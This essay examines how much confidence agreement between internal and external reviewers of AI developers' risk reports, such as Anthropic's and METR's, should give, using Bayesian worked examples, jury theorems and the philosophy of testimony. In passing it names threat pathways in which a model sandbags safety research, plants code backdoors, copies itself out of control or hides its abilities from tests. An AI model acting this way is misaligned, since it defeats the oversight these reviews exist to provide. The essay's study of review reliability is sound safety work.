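# What agreement between AI risk reviewers who share information tells us

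## Who reviews AI risk and what they share

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish assessments of how dangerous those models are, and other people review the assessments. Suppose a developer rates the risk from its newest model as "very low". A team of its employees whose job is to find fault with the assessment agrees, and so does an outside organisation that reads it. How much more confident in the rating should these two reviews make a reader?

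In October 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of Claude Opus 4 called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, both endorsed that level of risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. Before giving these verdicts, both had helped to shape the report through several rounds of revision, which led the authors to rethink much of their account of how harm could come about.

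When three reviewers agree, they may have made three independent judgments, or two may have followed the third without reaching the same view independently. Their verdicts alone are not enough to tell which happened. That depends on how each reviewer reached the verdict: what they read, who gave it to them, whether they already knew the developer's answer, and where they learned to think about such risks.

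### What a risk report contains

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Bowman and colleagues chose the name over "safety case" because a safety case implies that the developer has met a level of safety fixed in advance. A risk report only states how much risk the developer believes there is, so reviewers have no fixed threshold to judge it against. They endorse or reject a phrase such as "very low", and two reviewers can accept it with quite different probabilities in mind.

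Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model named Claude Mythos Preview, is based on the premise that the model can only do harm if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Anthropic estimated the chance of an attempt from tests of the model's behaviour, checks on its training data and experience with earlier models. It estimated the chance of success from the design and performance of the company's monitoring and security. It then applied both estimates to six pathways to harm, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden backdoors in code and the model copying itself out of the company's control. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

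Later reports have more parts. On misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend), Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. One limitation is that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes. One reviewer can reject two of the claims and still accept the conclusion, another can check two closely and take the other six on trust, and both reviews may open with the same one-line verdict.

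Most of the evidence for these claims comes from the company making them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

### The reviewers and their sources

An internal reviewer is a team that the developer employs to criticise its risk report. At Anthropic this is the Alignment Stress-Testing team. An internal team knows the company's systems and can easily talk to the people who ran the tests, but the company whose work it judges also pays its members.

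An external reviewer is a body outside the developer that assesses the report or the model. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The August report has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", which adds a reviewer whose own reliability is part of what is being assessed.

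Internal and external reviewers get information in much the same ways. They read drafts, often including passages the public never sees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. For the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic gave the redacted text to its Stress-Testing team and promised it to some external reviewers. Reviewers also ask the company questions and talk to its staff. Since October 2026, a METR team has had nearly the same access to Anthropic as an employee.

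Anthropic shows outside evaluators some information privately, and they publish their conclusions, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, which is a sensible aim. An outsider who knows more of what the developer knows can give a better-informed verdict, but if all that knowledge came from the developer, the two verdicts also have more sources in common. Access to raw records or permission to run new tests eases this problem, but access to more of the developer's own write-ups does not.

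### Which rules call for outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.0 introduced risk reports in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The company promises a report every three to six months. Staff experts draft each report, and the company must then ask for internal feedback on weak methods and gaps. The chief executive and a designated safety officer receive that feedback before they approve the report.

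External review is mandatory in fewer cases. Two conditions must hold together:

- The report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model passes it if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation.
- The public version leaves out so much that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree.

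Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether the conditions hold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, can also ask for an external review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic (2026) gave the trust both powers in April. Beyond these cases, the company says it will work toward regular external review, which it describes as an experiment.

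Each section of the report must go to at least one external reviewer, but Anthropic may divide the sections among reviewers according to their expertise. A report with three external reviewers could therefore have only one outside opinion on each section.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves. The Code allows exceptions, for instance when a developer has searched early for a suitable evaluator and found none. These evaluators test the model itself, rather than assessing an argument about it as outside reviewers do under Anthropic's policy, so they can find results that the developer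 never had.

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to hire an external auditor, both by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the deadlines it lists concerns what the auditors will see. By January all six companies should have an internal reviewer and an external one, but the public may not know whether the two use the same information.

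### Three things reviewers can agree on

Concurrence means that two or more reviewers reach the same conclusion about a risk. For example, the internal team and METR concurred in 2025 when both accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low. But reviewers can also agree or disagree about the reasoning and about whether the evidence is sufficient, and people who report that reviewers agree tend not to distinguish between these kinds of agreement.

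The conclusion is the estimate, and the reasoning is the explanation for it. Reviewers can reach the same estimate by different reasoning. One might think a model safe because it lacks the skill to deceive its overseers, and another because the company's monitoring would catch it. If both are right, two arguments support the conclusion, but if each thinks the other's argument fails, their agreement is much weaker than it looks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows a milder disagreement. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

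Sufficiency means that the report's evidence is enough to support its conclusion. A reviewer can believe that a model is safe and still find that the developer has failed to show it. For example, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's policy asks external reviewers to address adequacy of information, analytical rigour and disagreement with key claims separately, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has separate findings on the first two.

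Agreement on sufficiency is usually the most useful of these to a reader who wants to know what a risk report has added. Before reading the report, many experts would have guessed that the risk from a given model was low, so their agreement with its conclusion may reflect little more than that guess.

### Agreement and shared mistakes

Competent reviewers should often agree, because they are assessing the same model and it either is dangerous or isn't. Their agreement is a concern only if they tend to agree more than the truth explains.

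Reviewers are conditionally independent if, once the true state of the model is fixed, one reviewer's verdict gives no further information about another's. Two laboratories that test separate blood samples from the same patient come close to this. Both will probably detect a disease the patient has, but an error in one laboratory does not make an error in the other more likely. If a nurse instead put the wrong patient's name on a single vial and sent half to each laboratory, the results would agree and both would be wrong.

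Error correlation is the degree to which reviewers are wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. For example, two reviewers have highly correlated errors if both pass the one model in a batch that was hiding its abilities. Both can have good overall records and still make their rare mistakes on the same models. Direction matters because reviewers who err in opposite directions visibly disagree, which gives a reader reason to look again.

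A shared premise is a claim that several reviewers take from the same source without checking it themselves. For example, an internal team and an outside body might both accept the developer's figure for how much of a model's activity its monitors record. The figure may well be correct, but the reader has only one source for it, however many reviews repeat it.

Anchoring happens when the first figure, conclusion or framing a reviewer sees influences their later judgment. A reviewer who reads "very low" on the first page of a report may rate the risk "low", when they would have rated it "moderate" if they had started from the raw test results. This can happen even when every statement in the report is true. A shared premise, by contrast, can mislead even a reviewer who weighs everything perfectly.

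Reviewers can come to depend on one another, or on the developer, in three ways. The most obvious is by relying on the same evidence. If a test was faulty, or a model behaved well because it recognised the test, the result can mislead everyone who relies on it. Anthropic disclosed in the Mythos Preview report that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Reviewers could take those errors into account, but no reviewer would learn from the report about errors the company had missed. This dependence is clearest when the developer's document is the only source, as it was for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

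Sharing the developer's framing is a separate problem. The developer decides which threats to list, how to divide them up and what words to use for levels of risk. A reviewer can examine six pathways carefully and never think of a seventh. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's August report is that its threat modelling is sufficient, which invites reviewers to challenge it, but they then have to think of something that Anthropic did not. Fresh evidence only partly solves this, because an outside body that runs its own tests on the developer's list of threats will share any gaps in that list.

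Reviewers can also share a professional background. People who trained in one research community may expect the same failures and overlook the same ones, even if they read different documents and never see each other's conclusions. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers who have a financial stake in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. It also requires significant experience in testing models for dangerous capabilities and an understanding of how such tests can mislead. These requirements are reasonable, but they leave few reviewers to choose from. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Such ties could make reviewers less candid, but even entirely candid reviewers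 could share blind spots, and a conflict-of-interest rule does little to prevent that.

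## The arithmetic of agreement when errors are correlated

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate exactly how much weight to give a second agreeing review if we know how often reviewers make mistakes and how often they make the same ones. Nobody knows those figures for AI risk reviewers, so the numbers in the example below are illustrative.

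### One "low" verdict, then another

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a reviewer calls each model either "low risk" or "high risk". The reviewer calls 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones "low risk".

Suppose there are 100,000 models, of which 10,000 are dangerous and 90,000 are safe. The reviewer says "low" for 3,000 of the dangerous models and 85,500 of the safe ones, a total of 88,500 "low" verdicts. Of these, 3,000 are wrong, so a model with one "low" verdict has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous.

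The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before any review, the odds are 9 to 1 that the model is safe. The likelihood ratio of a verdict is its probability if the model is safe divided by its probability if the model is dangerous. Here that is 95% divided by 30%, or about 3.17. Multiplying 9 by that ratio gives odds of 28.5 to 1, which is again a 3.4% chance of danger.

A second reviewer with the same record also says "low". If the two are conditionally independent, the second misses 30% of the dangerous models that the first missed, the same rate as for dangerous models overall. That leaves 900 dangerous models and 81,225 safe ones with two "low" verdicts, so the chance that such a model is dangerous falls to 1.1%.

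Suppose instead that the second reviewer tends to go wrong where the first did. The second misses 80% of the dangerous models that the first missed, and agrees on 97% of the safe models that the first correctly called "low". Both reviewers now call 2,400 dangerous models and 82,935 safe ones "low", so a model with two "low" verdicts has a 2.8% chance of being dangerous. The second verdict has a likelihood ratio of only 97% divided by 80%, or about 1.2.

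| Verdicts | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| One "low" | 3,000 | 85,500 | 3.4% |
| Two "low", independent | 900 | 81,225 | 1.1% |
| Two "low", correlated | 2,400 | 82,935 | 2.8% |
| "Low" then "high", independent | 2,100 | 4,275 | 33% |
| "Low" then "high", correlated | 600 | 2,565 | 19% |

An independent second review lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points, while the correlated one lowers it by 0.6. A reader who assumes the reviews are independent would therefore expect about four times the reduction that the second review provides.

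The reviewers' separate track records are not enough to tell which case applies. In the correlated case, the second reviewer can still miss 3,000 dangerous models, 2,400 that the first reviewer also missed and 600 that the first caught. Each reviewer's miss rate would then be 30%, the same as in the independent case. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the reviewers' verdicts on the same models.

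### When the second reviewer disagrees

The last two rows of the table show the case where the second reviewer says "high" after the first has said "low". If their errors are independent, the chance of danger rises from 3.4% to 33%. If their errors are correlated, it rises to 19%. That is still an increase of more than 15 points, whereas a second "low" would have lowered the chance by about half a point.

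A second "low" from this reviewer does little to show whether the model is safe, because the reader should expect it 96% of the time after the first "low". The second reviewer will probably repeat the first one's answer whether it was right or wrong. Disagreement is rare in either case, but it happens 20% of the time when the first reviewer has missed a danger and only 3% of the time when the first was right. It is therefore almost seven times as likely if the model is dangerous.

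Bayes' rule also requires a reader's average probability after the next verdict, weighted by how likely each verdict is, to equal their current probability of 3.4%. Otherwise the reader could predict a change of mind and should have made it already. A 96% chance of a small fall therefore has to offset a 4% chance of a large rise.

A dissent of this kind is still wrong four times out of five, because 2,565 of the 3,165 models concerned are safe. It is a good reason to look again at the model, but not to conclude that the model is dangerous.

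Correlation can sometimes make dissent stronger evidence. *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) gives an example in which two experts judge whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The chance of sabotage is 50% before they report, and each expert working alone is wrong 20% of the time. Suppose one expert reads the other's report before writing her own. Pilditch and colleagues assumed that this halves her error rate if the report is right and doubles it if the report is wrong. If both experts then say "sabotage", the chance of sabotage is 90%, compared with 94% if they had worked separately. But if she says "sabotage" after reading a report that denies it, the chance is 60%, compared with 50% when two experts working separately disagree.

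In that case, reading a correct report makes the expert much less likely to contradict it, so when she does contradict a report she probably has a good reason. In the AI example, seeing or sharing the first reviewer's view does less good and more harm. It cuts the second reviewer's false alarms on safe models from 5% to 3%, but it also cuts her chance of catching a danger the first reviewer missed from 70% to 20%. If false alarms had fallen below about 1.4% instead, a correlated dissent would have moved the reader more than an independent one.

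Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) proved in *Dependencies in evidential reports* that dependence between sources can be an advantage when their reports conflict or when only some of them have arrived. In the crash example, when only one expert has reported, a verdict of "sabotage" raises the chance of sabotage to 84% if she has read her colleague's work and to 80% if she has not, because a verdict reached after reading it already reflects some of what the colleague found.

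People do not reason this way without help. In the 2018 study, 200 Americans estimated how reading a colleague's report would change an expert's error rate. The researchers used each person's estimates to work out whether the dependent or the separate pair of experts gave more support for sabotage. When the experts agreed, 46% of participants picked the answer that followed from their own estimates. When the experts contradicted each other, only 36% did, about what guessing among the three options would produce. Participants tended to prefer separate experts even when their own estimates favoured the dependent pair. A reader of AI risk reviews with the same habit would be right to discount an outside body's agreement with the developer, but would also discount its objections by mistake.

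### A fault that every reviewer shares

Even many more reviewers than the two in the example so far would not settle the matter if the same flaw affected all of them. Suppose every reviewer relies on a faulty test that makes them all miss the same 20% of dangerous models.

However many reviewers there are, the chance that they all say "low" about a dangerous model is then at least 20%. The chance that they all say "low" about a safe model is at most 100%, so the likelihood ratio of a unanimous "low" is at most 100% divided by 20%, which is 5. If the odds that the model is safe start at 9 to 1, a unanimous "low" can raise them to at most 45 to 1. The chance that the model is dangerous is then still at least 1 in 46, or about 2.2%, no matter how many reviewers agree.

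Two independent reviewers from the original example have a combined likelihood ratio of about 10, which even a thousand reviewers with this shared fault cannot match. Halving the fault, so that it hides 10% of dangerous models, would lower the floor to about 1.1%, and halving it again would lower it to about 0.6%. After the first few reviewers, reducing the shared fault helps much more than adding reviewers.

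Adding reviewers quickly brings the share of dangerous models they all miss close to the floor set by their shared fault. Say each reviewer still misses 30% of dangerous models, with 20 points due to the shared fault and the rest due to separate slips. One reviewer misses 30%, two both miss about 21%, and three all miss just over 20%. Nearly all the benefit of adding reviewers comes from the second, who catches most of the first one's separate slips.

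A large unanimous group can even be weaker evidence than a small one. If each reviewer also raises a false alarm on 5% of safe models, independently of the others, ten reviewers will all say "low" about a safe model only 60% of the time, and about a dangerous one 20% of the time because of the shared fault. The likelihood ratio is 3, slightly worse than for a single reviewer, and the chance of danger is 3.6%. Ten people working separately should occasionally produce an objection, so when nobody objects, the shared fault becomes a more likely explanation.

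Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved a general version of the ceiling. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the hair misleads every juror. Anyone who knew that a defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors acquit would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. So the jurors' votes are independent only once the evidence is fixed, not just the truth.

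Their model therefore has two sources of error. The evidence may point the wrong way, and a juror may misread it. They define a competent juror as one who usually reads the evidence as an ideal observer would, meaning someone who does not know the truth but interprets the available evidence as well as anyone could. Adding jurors cancels out the misreadings but does not improve the evidence, so as the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Depending on how much certainty the court demands, even a unanimous jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, however large it is.

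Reviewers who all work from one developer's risk report are in much the same position. If the report would reassure even an ideal reader about one dangerous model in five, that fraction limits how much the reviewers' agreement can show, however many there are.

### How many independent reviewers a group is worth

Some reviewers give a number, such as a probability of catastrophe, and a reader might average the numbers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, often a much smaller number. For n judges whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another, the effective number is:

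n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. If each judge's error has variance v, a standard measure of spread, the average error of k independent judges has variance v/k. If the errors of any two judges have correlation r, the average error of n judges has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), because the judges share part of their errors. Setting the two variances equal and solving for k gives the effective number.

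| Judges consulted | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

As n grows, the effective number of reviewers approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited supply of reviewers is worth two independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, gives correlations of 0.60 to 0.97 for professional forecasters, which suggests that correlations this high are common. But forecasts also move together because they track the same truth.

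The formula rests on several assumptions. Clemen and Winkler focused mainly on numerical estimates whose errors jointly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The simple version also assumes that all judges are equally accurate, that the errors of every pair are equally correlated, and that errors average out to zero. If all the reviewers lean towards reassurance, their average will too, however many there are.

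Verdicts of "low" and "high" don't give a single r to put into the formula. In the worked example, the correlation between the two reviewers is about 0.7 on dangerous models and 0.4 on safe ones. The correlation is also unlikely to be the same for every pair when an internal team, an outside body and an AI model review the same report. The table is therefore a good guide to how fast the returns diminish, but a poor way to score an actual set of reviews.

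Broomell and Budescu describe Hogarth's 1978 analysis, which predicts how well a group's average tracks the truth from how well its members track it individually and how closely they track one another. If three reviewers' estimates each have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth and 0.8 with each other, their average has a correlation of 0.64 with the truth, barely better than one of them alone. With three slightly worse reviewers, at 0.55 with the truth but only 0.4 with each other, the average reaches 0.71. A developer choosing a third reviewer might therefore do better with a competent outsider than with the best person from the same small field.

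Low correlation is not good in itself, though, because two careless reviewers can look independent just by making many random mistakes. Broomell and Budescu modelled judges who weigh a common set of clues and add some random error. The judges' estimates became more alike when the clues were more closely related, when there were more clues, and when the judges weighted them similarly. The estimates became less alike when the judges added more random error.

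A correlation also doesn't show what caused it. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) point out in *The problem of dependency* that sharing evidence, conferring and having similar backgrounds can all produce the same pattern of agreement but have different effects when circumstances change.

### Condorcet's theorem and its replacement

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, gives a mathematical basis for the hope that many agreeing judges must be right. It considers a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, with the same probability for everyone, and that their votes are independent. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority decision, and that likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows.

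If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 84% in a group of five. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give the example of 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, whose majority would be wrong about once in eight billion decisions. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the theorem's premises, since no real electorate is infallible.

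The assumption that reviewers' errors are independent fails. In their example, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and stops them from talking to one another. The advisers' errors are still correlated because they all read the same published accounts, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. Separating AI reviewers would also leave their errors correlated if they all received the same risk report and had learned to read such reports in the same research community.

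One possible repair is to assume that voters are independent only once everything that influences several of them, including the evidence and background theories, is held fixed. That is far more plausible, but it makes Condorcet's other premise, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. People are usually right across a broad range of questions, but on a question where the shared evidence is misleading, most of them will probably be wrong, and adding voters then makes a wrong majority more likely.

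Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with voters who are right 99% of the time on easy questions and 49% of the time on difficult ones. Half the questions are easy and half are difficult, so a single voter is right 74% of the time. A very large group voting by majority gets every easy question right and every difficult one wrong, so it is right only half the time, less often than a single voter.

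Their replacement theorem rules out such cases with a weaker assumption about competence. Voters can do worse than chance on some questions, but their probability of being right must be above 50% by any given margin at least as often as it is below 50% by that margin. Under this assumption and the revised version of independence, larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones. But as groups grow, their success rate approaches the share of questions that are easy, plus half the share on which voters do exactly as well as a coin toss. If 80% of questions are easy and 20% are difficult, the limit is 80%.

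Suppose voters are right 80% of the time on the easy questions and 20% of the time on the difficult ones. Overall, one voter is right 68% of the time, a majority vote of three 74% and a majority vote of five 77%. Each addition helps a little less, and no group is right more than 80% of the time.

Dangerous models may well be the hardest to judge, since a model that hides its abilities produces reassuring evidence. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reviewer judges these models. If only one model in ten is dangerous, a reviewer who calls everything "low risk" is right 90% of the time. Reviewers who miss 60% of dangerous models can also have a good overall record, but adding more of them makes their majority more likely to pass a dangerous model.

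Condorcet's original conclusion could nearly hold in one situation, when each new judge produces fresh evidence. If several doctors each run a separate test on a patient, for example, a larger group has more information rather than just more interpretations of the same evidence. Even then, the conclusion could fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that something in the patient's physiology could skew every test. Similarly, a model that detects when people are testing it could skew the results of several outside bodies, even if each runs its own experiments.

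Jury theorems also concern majority votes, whereas AI risk reviewers issue a handful of separate reports, which a reader can weigh by the quality of their arguments. The theorems are more useful for explaining what limits the value of agreement as evidence than for scoring two or three reviews.

### The missing measurements

Nobody has measured any of the quantities in these calculations for AI risk reviewers: what share of frontier models is dangerous, how often a given reviewer passes a dangerous model or objects to a safe one, how often a second reviewer repeats the first one's miss, and what share of dangerous models would get past every reviewer because of a fault the reviewers share.

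How often each reviewer misses danger may matter more than whether the reviewers are independent. In the worked example, the risk after two "low" verdicts is 1.1% if the reviewers are independent and 3.4% if the second merely copies the first. After a single "low" verdict, doubling the first reviewer's miss rate from 30% to 60% raises the risk from 3.4% to 6.6%.

Agreement cannot replace the missing data. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert panels whose forecasts could later be checked against outcomes, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

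The figures also would not be enough for every case. Pilditch and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual Bayesian tools work for a few sources with simple links but cannot properly represent a network of people who keep talking to one another. The rounds of revision behind Anthropic's 2025 report are harder to model than one reviewer reading another's finished verdict.

Measuring how often reviewers share a miss would require each reviewer's verdicts on a set of models already known to be dangerous. With 100 such models and a miss rate of 30%, the first reviewer would miss about 30. If the second also missed 24 of those 30, the estimated rate of shared misses would be 80%, give or take about 14 points. In the worked example, that uncertainty alone would put the risk after two "low" verdicts anywhere from 2.3% to 3.3%.

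## What a second reader of the same evidence can check

Even without error rates, a reader can often find out how a second reviewer came to agree with the first. Philosophers of testimony, who study belief based on what other people say, have long argued about when such agreement counts as evidence.

### When a second believer adds nothing

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree on a subject she can't judge for herself. Counting how many other experts take each side won't always help her. Suppose one of the two is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as he is, since they are right whenever he is, but a thousand of them give her no more reason to believe him than he gave her alone. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people who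 all accepted it uncritically gives her no more reason to believe it than hearing it from one of them.

Goldman proved the point with Bayes' rule. Suppose X and Y both believe a claim, H. The likelihood ratio for their two beliefs together is the ratio for X's belief alone, multiplied by:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y is a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so multiplying by this fraction changes nothing. The fraction is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, which makes the fraction greater than 1. The correlated reviewer in the earlier worked example narrowly met this condition,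 agreeing 97% of the time when X was right and 80% when X was wrong.

Y can meet this condition by reaching the belief without X's help, for example by running a separate experiment. Y can also meet it by listening to X's reasons, thinking of objections that X never considered, and agreeing only after finding that those objections fail. Most reviewers of a developer's risk report work in this second way, so their agreement can still be worth something, but a reviewer who would have endorsed a bad report as readily as a good one adds nothing.

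The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who doesn't know whether experts are independent may assume they are and count them separately. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they never influence each other. If he is right, a reader of AI risk reviews needs a reason to think the reviewers are independent before counting them separately.

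### Followers who use their own judgment

David Coady replied that a follower may be a good judge of whom to follow, an ability he calls meta-expertise. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe his example of people who trust a local weather forecaster because they know her record. Such people might be good at telling which forecasters to believe even if they are bad at forecasting the weather themselves. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive for climate science, because even if most climate scientists rely on the work of a few colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues are competent.

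For example, suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good or poor, and that good forecasters are right 90% of the time and poor ones 60% of the time. Her prediction of rain is then 75% likely to be right. A neighbour who knows something of her record repeats good forecasters' predictions 80% of the time and poor forecasters' predictions 40% of the time. If he repeats her prediction, its chance of being right rises to 80%.

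The neighbour knows nothing about the weather, but he meets Goldman's condition because he is more likely to repeat a correct prediction (64%) than a mistaken one (48%). But the chance that the forecaster is right can't go above 90%, however many neighbours vouch for her, because they can at most establish that she is a good forecaster. Similarly, a reviewer who accepts a result because the developer's staff are competent gives a reader some reason to trust the staff, but hasn't checked the result.

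Coady also argued that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people tend to pass on only what they find plausible. Alexandra objects that what a group finds plausible depends on what it already believes, so a false rumour that fits the group's other mistakes will spread easily. Research has found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and become more accurate over time. But people at work have a stake in the truth, know which colleagues are reliable, and often have relevant information of their own. AI safety researchers probably meet the first two conditions, but reviewers who have only the developer's report don't meet the third.

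Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013. She distinguishes blind reliance on a source from "autonomous reliance", in which a person assesses the source's reliability, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what she already believes. Lackey argues that a person who does this adds support even if her belief rests entirely on someone else's word. She accepts that a blind copier adds nothing, but says this is because he is irrational and therefore no longer the equal of the person he copies.

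To explain her view, Alves and Posselt describe a case in which two specialists separately read a new book in their field, which contains the only evidence for some claim, and both come to believe the claim. A novice who hears from both has more reason to believe it than if she had heard from only one. Two people reviewing the same risk report are in a similar position. The conclusion seems right within limits, since each specialist might have spotted a bad argument that the other missed. But if the author invented a believable measurement, both would probably accept it.

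Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a case in which agreement among rational people adds no evidence beyond a single opinion. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken from its strut, without copying one another. The method is right 90% of the time, and none of them ever misapplies it. If they all say the chicken is male, the chance that it is male is 90%, the same as if only one of them had said so, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would agree. On Barnett's account, one opinion depends completely on a second if someone who knew only the second could have been certain what the first would be.

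He also considers Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam and then checks it. If Chad's checks never lead him to change an answer, his agreement adds no evidence. Suppose instead that Beth is right five times in six (83%), and that Chad catches half of her mistakes. An answer they agree on is then right 91% of the time. If Chad were as good as Beth and had worked separately, it would be right 96% of the time. Copying and checking therefore improves on Beth's accuracy a little over half as much as separate work would.

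If Chad had only assessed Beth's general reliability, his agreement would add nothing beyond that assessment. A reader who knew that he trusted Beth would have learned just as much if he had fallen ill and missed the exam.

Coady and Lackey are right that someone who relies entirely on another person can add support. But in each of their convincing cases, the follower could have refused to follow, and would have been more likely to refuse if the source was wrong. These cases meet Goldman's condition, so they count against the claim that dependent opinions are worthless but not against his argument. Lackey's account describes how a careful person behaves, but someone can do everything on her list and still have no chance of catching a particular error.

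Barnett suggests that someone persuaded by an argument ask how likely they were to accept it if it was good, and how likely if it was bad. A reader can ask the same about a reviewer. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is useful evidence because it shows that METR does not approve everything it reads. But occasional disagreement isn't enough. In another of Barnett's examples, a student copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, and then he writes the opposite. He disagrees with her one time in six, but a reader learns nothing from this about whether she is right, because his disagreements have nothing to do with her mistakes.

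It also matters whether the second reviewer sets aside the first reviewer's conclusion when giving an opinion on the evidence. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén describes a doctor who gives a second opinion. She may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and say what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even though her overall belief gives some weight to her colleague's view. Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, agreement among experts who do this is a more reliable guide to the truth. They can still use one another's evidence and arguments, as long as they don't take the conclusion on trust. Likewise, a reviewer could get every document from the developer and still give her own opinion on what the documents support.

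### Four kinds of independence

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish four things that people might mean when they call opinions independent:

- **Unconditional independence:** one person's opinion gives no information about another's.
- **State-conditional independence:** it gives no further information once the truth is fixed. This is what "conditional independence" has meant so far.
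- **Common-cause-conditional independence:** it gives no further information once everything that influences more than one of the opinions is fixed.
- **Problem-conditional independence:** it gives no further information once both the truth and those common influences are fixed.

Competent jurors' votes are almost never unconditionally independent, because they all tend towards the truth. Once we know whether the defendant is guilty, that source of correlation is gone, but others remain. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, sunny weather makes every juror more lenient. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, one vote to acquit is evidence that the day was sunny, which makes a second vote to acquit more likely.

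Fixing the weather as well solves that problem. But fixing all the common influences isn't always enough, because sometimes the truth is not among them. Suppose the jurors know that the defendant bought cyanide. The purchase influences their opinions and made the murder more likely, but the murder itself had no effect on what they think. Fixing the purchase therefore leaves open whether the defendant is guilty, and we can't say how often the jurors are right without fixing that too. This is why Dietrich and Spiekermann need the fourth kind.

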